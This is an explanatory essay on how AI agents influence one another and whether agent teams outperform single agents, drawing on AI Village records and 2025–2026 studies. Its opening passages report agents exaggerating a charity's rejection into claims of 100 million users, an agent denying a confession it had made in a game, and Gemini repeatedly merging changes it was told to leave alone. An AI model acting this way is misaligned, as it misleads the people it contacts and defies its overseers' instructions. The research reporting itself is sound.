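Sonnet soon corrected that mistake, but errors last longer once agents write them down. Asterisk describes a campaign in which the agents offered charities a website for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated it as proof of interest and saved it in memory to mention in every later email. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Confident claims became milder in the transmission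 chains but grew stronger in this campaign, perhaps because the agents were trying to persuade someone.

The group could also abandon a true belief. In a game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the chat, then denied it. Another agent produced timestamped logs of the messages. Some agents still couldn't find the confession, and the agent that had first pointed it out apologized for spreading unverified information.

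Useful habits spread too. During a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced in a shared chat which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and, in Tekofsky's judgement, scored more than they would have alone. When the team reran the contest without the chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. That comparison makes this stronger evidence than most of the Village's stories, although Tekofsky doesn't give the number of runs.

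With other habits, it is harder to tell whether agents picked them up from each other. Asterisk observed that when one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others do the same, but they may all have run out of obvious work at about the same time. Kimi K2.6 joined a 2026 fundraiser in its last days, flooded message boards for agents and then waited. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, suggests that it may have picked up every bad habit in the group, but it might have behaved the same way if it had been alone in the village.

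When agents reach the same idea separately, an observer could easily think that one got it from another. On one day in May 2026, for example, the team had split the agents between two chat rooms and told them all to improve their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that "rules in memory don't run themselves", meaning that an agent should turn a rule into a step it carries out at a fixed point. GPT-5.5 agreed, replied that it was already trying to design around this problem, and wrote a script to block duplicate messages. Opus's remark may therefore not have prompted the script, although AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) presents the remark as the day's guiding principle. Agents in both rooms also separately settled on nearly the same arrangement, a short internal memory that points to files stored elsewhere.

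Agents may build such stores without learning from them. According to Asterisk, the Village's agents write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, and they rediscover lessons they have already written down.

Tekofsky reports that the newer GPT-5.2 has not shown o3's habit of making up resources, and that models from late 2025 stay on task for longer. These models can still be affected by one another's errors, since the blog mix-up and the denied confession both involved Claude models from late 2025.

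Agents can also correct one another, at least for a time. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks insisting that an adversary was sabotaging its computer, and the team asked the other agents to help. In AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), fifteen agents urged it to run simple network tests. The tests found nothing wrong, and Gemini withdrew its theory that afternoon. AI Digest reports that the retraction didn't last long.

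In November, Gemini was helping with a census of AI agents and kept approving and merging changes that were not its job to handle. GPT-6 Astra ordered it several times to stop. Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction" each time, but then acted on a command meant for another agent.

Binksmith has released more than a year of the Village's transcripts, so researchers could now count how often agents adopt a false claim or drop a habit after a rebuke. In AI Digest's count of requests, Gemini agreed to 96% of 450 from other agents, and its follow-through rate was 88%. Agents therefore seem to have a good deal of influence over one another's next action. An order to stop is harder to follow than most requests, because the agent has to keep obeying it in every later session.

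## Whether interaction produces new capabilities

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked why one copy of a model would know a trick that another doesn't. He guessed that copies discover different things in their own projects, and experiments with shared memory support this. Much more evidence would be needed to support Tabarrok's claim that a network of agents is becoming a superintelligence.

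### What copies can teach one another

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) comes close to testing Alexander's guess directly. Its agents used ExpeL, a program that saves an agent's successful attempts and draws general rules from them. Ten agents each worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, and each could read what the others had saved. By the end, their success rate was 62%, which an agent working alone needed 500 questions to reach.

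Copies can therefore learn from one another's experience. But the ten agents together had also answered 500 questions, so sharing saved time without reducing the total experience needed. The benefit is probably smaller among agents with unrelated jobs, because an agent in this experiment could often look up how another had handled the same question.

How much a saved lesson helps also depends on the model. *SEAR* (2026) studied agents that control robots and leave a library of skills for later tasks. An inherited library helped most when the model sometimes succeeded without it, but not reliably. It helped less with weak models, which wrote little worth saving, and with strong models, which had little left to gain. Wrong beliefs saved in the library also carried over from one task to the next.

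Some tips contain nothing new for copies of the same agent. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) reports that many OpenClaw agents had settled on similar ways of organizing their memory, with a long-term file, daily logs, notes on tools and skill files. They probably got much of this layout from OpenClaw itself. One agent described a less obvious system of search and caching that it said had cut its token use by 95%. If the figure is right, most copies would benefit from hearing about it.

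A shared store of lessons can also fill up with near-duplicates, which can crowd out other lessons because an agent retrieves only a few entries at a time. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), refines each user's lessons before merging them into the common pool, and keeps personal constraints apart from advice that others could use. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a system that merges written lessons every few days but passes on executable skills unchanged, each with a record of its successes and failures. That record is a better basis for choosing a skill than its download count.

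### Four reasons a group might do better

| Reason | How it helps | What to compare the group with |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | Ten agents make ten attempts, and the best one counts | Ten agents that never communicate, or one agent with ten times the budget |
| Division of labour | Members work on different parts of a task | One agent that does every part with the same total budget |
| Pooled knowledge | Members combine facts that no single member has | One agent that has all the facts |
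| Cumulative culture | Members improve on one another's improvements | Equally many agents, with the same total budget, that improve only on their own work |

The most important comparison is between the group and a single agent given the same total computation. Without this comparison, a group's success may show only that more computation helps.

### Spending the same budget on one agent

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compared five agents that shared their progress, five that played separately, and a single agent with five times the usual number of actions. The agents played two multi-level games, LP85 and SB26, chosen because communication helps in them. On LP85, the communicating team finished the game in 65% of trials, the best of the five separate agents never got past level 3, and the single agent's success rate peaked at 10%. The gap was much smaller on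 SB26, where the team solved the final level in 15% of trials, the best separate agent in about 8%, and the single agent in none.

The result reversed when each team member got only a fifth of the usual action budget, so that the whole team had as many actions as one ordinary agent. The single agent then did better on both games, apparently because an agent needs enough time to find something out before it can share it.

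Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, with 12 tasks that included writing fast code for graphics chips and formalizing a mathematical proof. Each agent ran on the model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours and could check its score at any time. The researchers ran 100 agents either separately or in ten teams of ten, and kept the best result from each setup. Team members shared a forum and had no manager.

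The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. The largest gain was on the proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues treat scores as following a bell curve. The expected best of N attempts is then

best = μ + σ × a

The best of N attempts should score about μ + aσ, where μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is its standard deviation, and a is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. Sharing raises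 the teams' average by more than they lose from having fewer attempts to choose from. The formula correctly predicts whether teams or separate agents win on nine of the 12 tasks, but it does badly where many agents fail outright.

A single team of 100 gets no benefit from choosing among attempts. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one, it scored worse than ten teams of ten and worse than a team of 64. On two of the tasks, it also scored worse than 100 agents that never communicated. The likely cause is copying, which spreads a good solution fast but stops a large team from exploring alternatives. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. In Henrich's model a larger group always improves faster, but the model assumes that the members' attempts stay varied.

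The evidence on large teams is limited to between one and five runs for each size. The forum's index also showed teams of 64 and 100 only the newest and unread posts, so better software might help them. Still, these results don't support the idea that connecting every agent to every other makes the group as capable as possible.

On the one task where Wang and colleagues tried giving a single agent more time, increasing it from six hours to 12 raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two communicating agents with six hours each used the same total agent time and raised the average by 5.4 points.

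Spending money on a better model can work as well as spending it on a team. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For the price of five Sol agents, Qwen teams got better results on four of eight tasks. When the researchers built teams from a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teamwork helped little on tasks that were already easy for that model.

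### Dividing the work

Wang and colleagues' tasks suit groups unusually well because an automatic scorer picks out the best result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams on more ordinary work. It compared a single agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models and giving each design the same maximum total number of steps. In one design, the agents worked separately and the program simply joined their outputs. The others had a manager, open discussion or both. The table gives each design's change in success rate relative to the single agent, averaged over models.

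| Kind of task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software faults | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The average over all of these was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained because it splits naturally, with one agent reading regulatory news, another searching company filings and a third assessing the effects on operations. Crafting steps have to happen in order. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. The managed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages used up steps the team needed.

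Using a team also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and newer models will exceed that rate on more tasks. DeepSeek's results in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggest that the pattern still holds.

The budgets were less equal than they look, because messages between agents also use tokens. Kim and colleagues report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The extra computation may explain part of the teams' gain in finance, but they did worse in crafting despite it.

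Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested newer models without trying to match the budgets of teams and single agents. A lead agent had to rebuild a program using its documentation and a working copy whose code it couldn't read. It could hand parts of the job to worker agents. Teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol beat a Sol agent working alone, but cost three to seven times as much. The teams' advantage could come from division of labour or just from more computation.

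In comparisons among teams, a lead agent that used workers only for planning did as well as one that used them for planning, coding and testing, at half the cost. Planning meant probing the program to find out what it did, and several workers could do that at once without interfering with one another. Adding coders split the program into more files, which the lead had to put together. Cheaper models could also do the planning, but when they wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead alone. On another set of tasks, where the agents started with the program's file layout, extra coders helped more than extra planners.

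Results on managers are mixed. Kim and colleagues got their best result in finance from a managed team, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, managed teams did worse on three tasks than agents that never communicated. This may be because a manager helps catch errors when agents have no scorer to check their own work, but mostly keeps them waiting when they have one.

### Pooling what members know

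Agents could also reach answers together that none could reach alone, if each shared the information that only it had found. Psychologists test this in people with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. Human groups are bad at this. According to *Consilience* (2026), people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that several members know than facts that only one member knows.

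Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents 65 tasks in which the relevant facts were divided among them. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that the others know different things.

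Across 15 models, groups found the right answer 30.1% of the time, while single agents that had all the facts found it 80.7% of the time. Larger models and better individual reasoning did not reliably help. The best group, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. They were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% when they had all the facts.

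Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Each group size had different tasks, mostly only five to seven, so the exact trend is uncertain.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. When every agent had to state everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only asking agents to share everything worked less well, and GPT-4.1 groups were right 46.7% of the time on three tasks. GPT-4.1 groups did better with a short procedure, which led them to the right answer 80.0% of the time on the 18 tasks. Each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting.

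Training can help as well. *TeamGym* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to take part in group decisions where each member has different facts. On one set of financial questions, most of the improvement came from better communication, such as who spoke next and when the discussion ended, and little from a better final decision.

Like an agent in these tests, an agent on a forum doesn't know what the others lack. It may never post its most useful discovery if nothing suggests that the discovery is unusual. Asking would help, but agents on Moltbook seldom do.

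### Improvements that build on one another

The best controlled evidence of cumulative culture comes from Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*. Their agents rewrite their own software, meaning the tools, prompts and working procedures around a language model whose weights stay fixed. It works like this:

1. The program picks two agents from an archive, favouring those that score well and solve different problems from the rest.
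2. Each agent reads both agents' past code changes, along with the record of a task that each failed.
3. Each agent decides what to improve and edits its own code.
4. The program tests the new versions and adds those that work to the archive.

The baseline was the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which each agent learns only from its own records. Both methods produced the same number of agents and cost about the same, roughly $13,000 each on the main test.

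| Test | At the start | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Some of the rise from the starting scores came from a better model, since Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through. They switched at the same stage for both methods, so the better model doesn't explain the gap of 14 to 20 points between them.

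The gap came from whether agents could share tools. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the improvement. The best agent in the sharing group had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent without sharing had five. Agents in other branches had invented the other four but had no way to pass them on.

This is cumulative culture on a small scale. Only two agents share in each round, and a program chooses what they read. The rule for picking parents may account for part of the gain. Weng and colleagues also report only one score for each method and don't show how much scores would vary across repeated runs.

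Agents have also built on one another's work publicly on EinsteinArena, a site where they work on unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has an automatic scorer, a leaderboard and a discussion board, and any agent can download the best solutions so far. The site opened on 19 March 2026, and by May agents had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems, as Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*.

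One of these was the kissing number in 11 dimensions. The kissing number is how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact number, and the best arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres. The agents looked for one with 594:

1. An agent called CHRONOS submitted arrangements in which spheres overlapped. It gradually reduced the overlap but remained far from a valid solution.
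2. A second agent, Gradient, found a different kind of arrangement, with an overlap score of 0.156. Several agents, including CHRONOS, made small improvements to it.
3. An agent called alpha_omega_agents broke the deadlock with another new arrangement, which scored 0.0119.
4. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi refined that one. KawaiiCorgi replaced the official score with a smoother formula that was easier to minimize, which reduced the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.
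5. KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers. It made them exact, and the arrangement of 594 spheres became provably valid.
6. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method. The agents reached 600 and found that all their solutions from 594 to 600 shared 496 spheres. By adding 108 others to these, they reached 604.

KawaiiCorgi worked from an arrangement that alpha_omega_agents had published, so at least one agent clearly built on another's result. Some of the earlier links are less certain, because Bianchi and colleagues inferred them from how similar the submissions were. People also played a part, since ten of the 11 spheres added to the record came after the researchers set agents to work on the extension. The owners' role is unknown because the site doesn't ask who runs an agent.

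The case doesn't show that the network was necessary. Nobody tested a single agent with the same total budget, which is unknown. The previous record of 593 came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system working by itself. On another of the 11 problems, a separate system called SimpleTES later beat EinsteinArena's record slightly. Some of the progress also seems to have come from extra computation. In a problem about how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves, one agent improved on earlier work by using 100,000 intervals instead of 50,000. After others refined its solution, another agent set the record with 400,000.

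### How fast the gains come, and whether they last

Some of these gains came quickly. A better solution spread through most of a team in ten minutes, teams outperformed separate agents within 12 hours, and EinsteinArena's records took about two months. For comparison, the kissing number record in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for roughly 40 years until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022, so progress had already sped up before the agents arrived.

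All of these fast gains came on tasks where a program could score each attempt, so agents could tell which solutions were worth copying. The hidden-profile tasks had no such scorer, and neither does most advice on a forum. There is no comparable evidence that networks of agents improve quickly at work whose quality is hard to judge.

A gain outlasts the group if the agents have stored it somewhere. Weng and colleagues tested their best agent by itself, replacing the model it had evolved with with various GPT and Claude models. It still beat the starting agent with every model on both tests, because the improvements were in its code. Other benefits depend on having a partner. When the researchers planted a fault in an agent's software, the agent repaired it in 1.4 rounds on average if paired with a healthy agent, but took five alone.

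For most teams of agents, nobody has checked whether interaction gives the members new capabilities. Wang and colleagues kept each team's best solution but didn't test whether the team's members, working alone on a new task, would do better than agents that had never been in a team.
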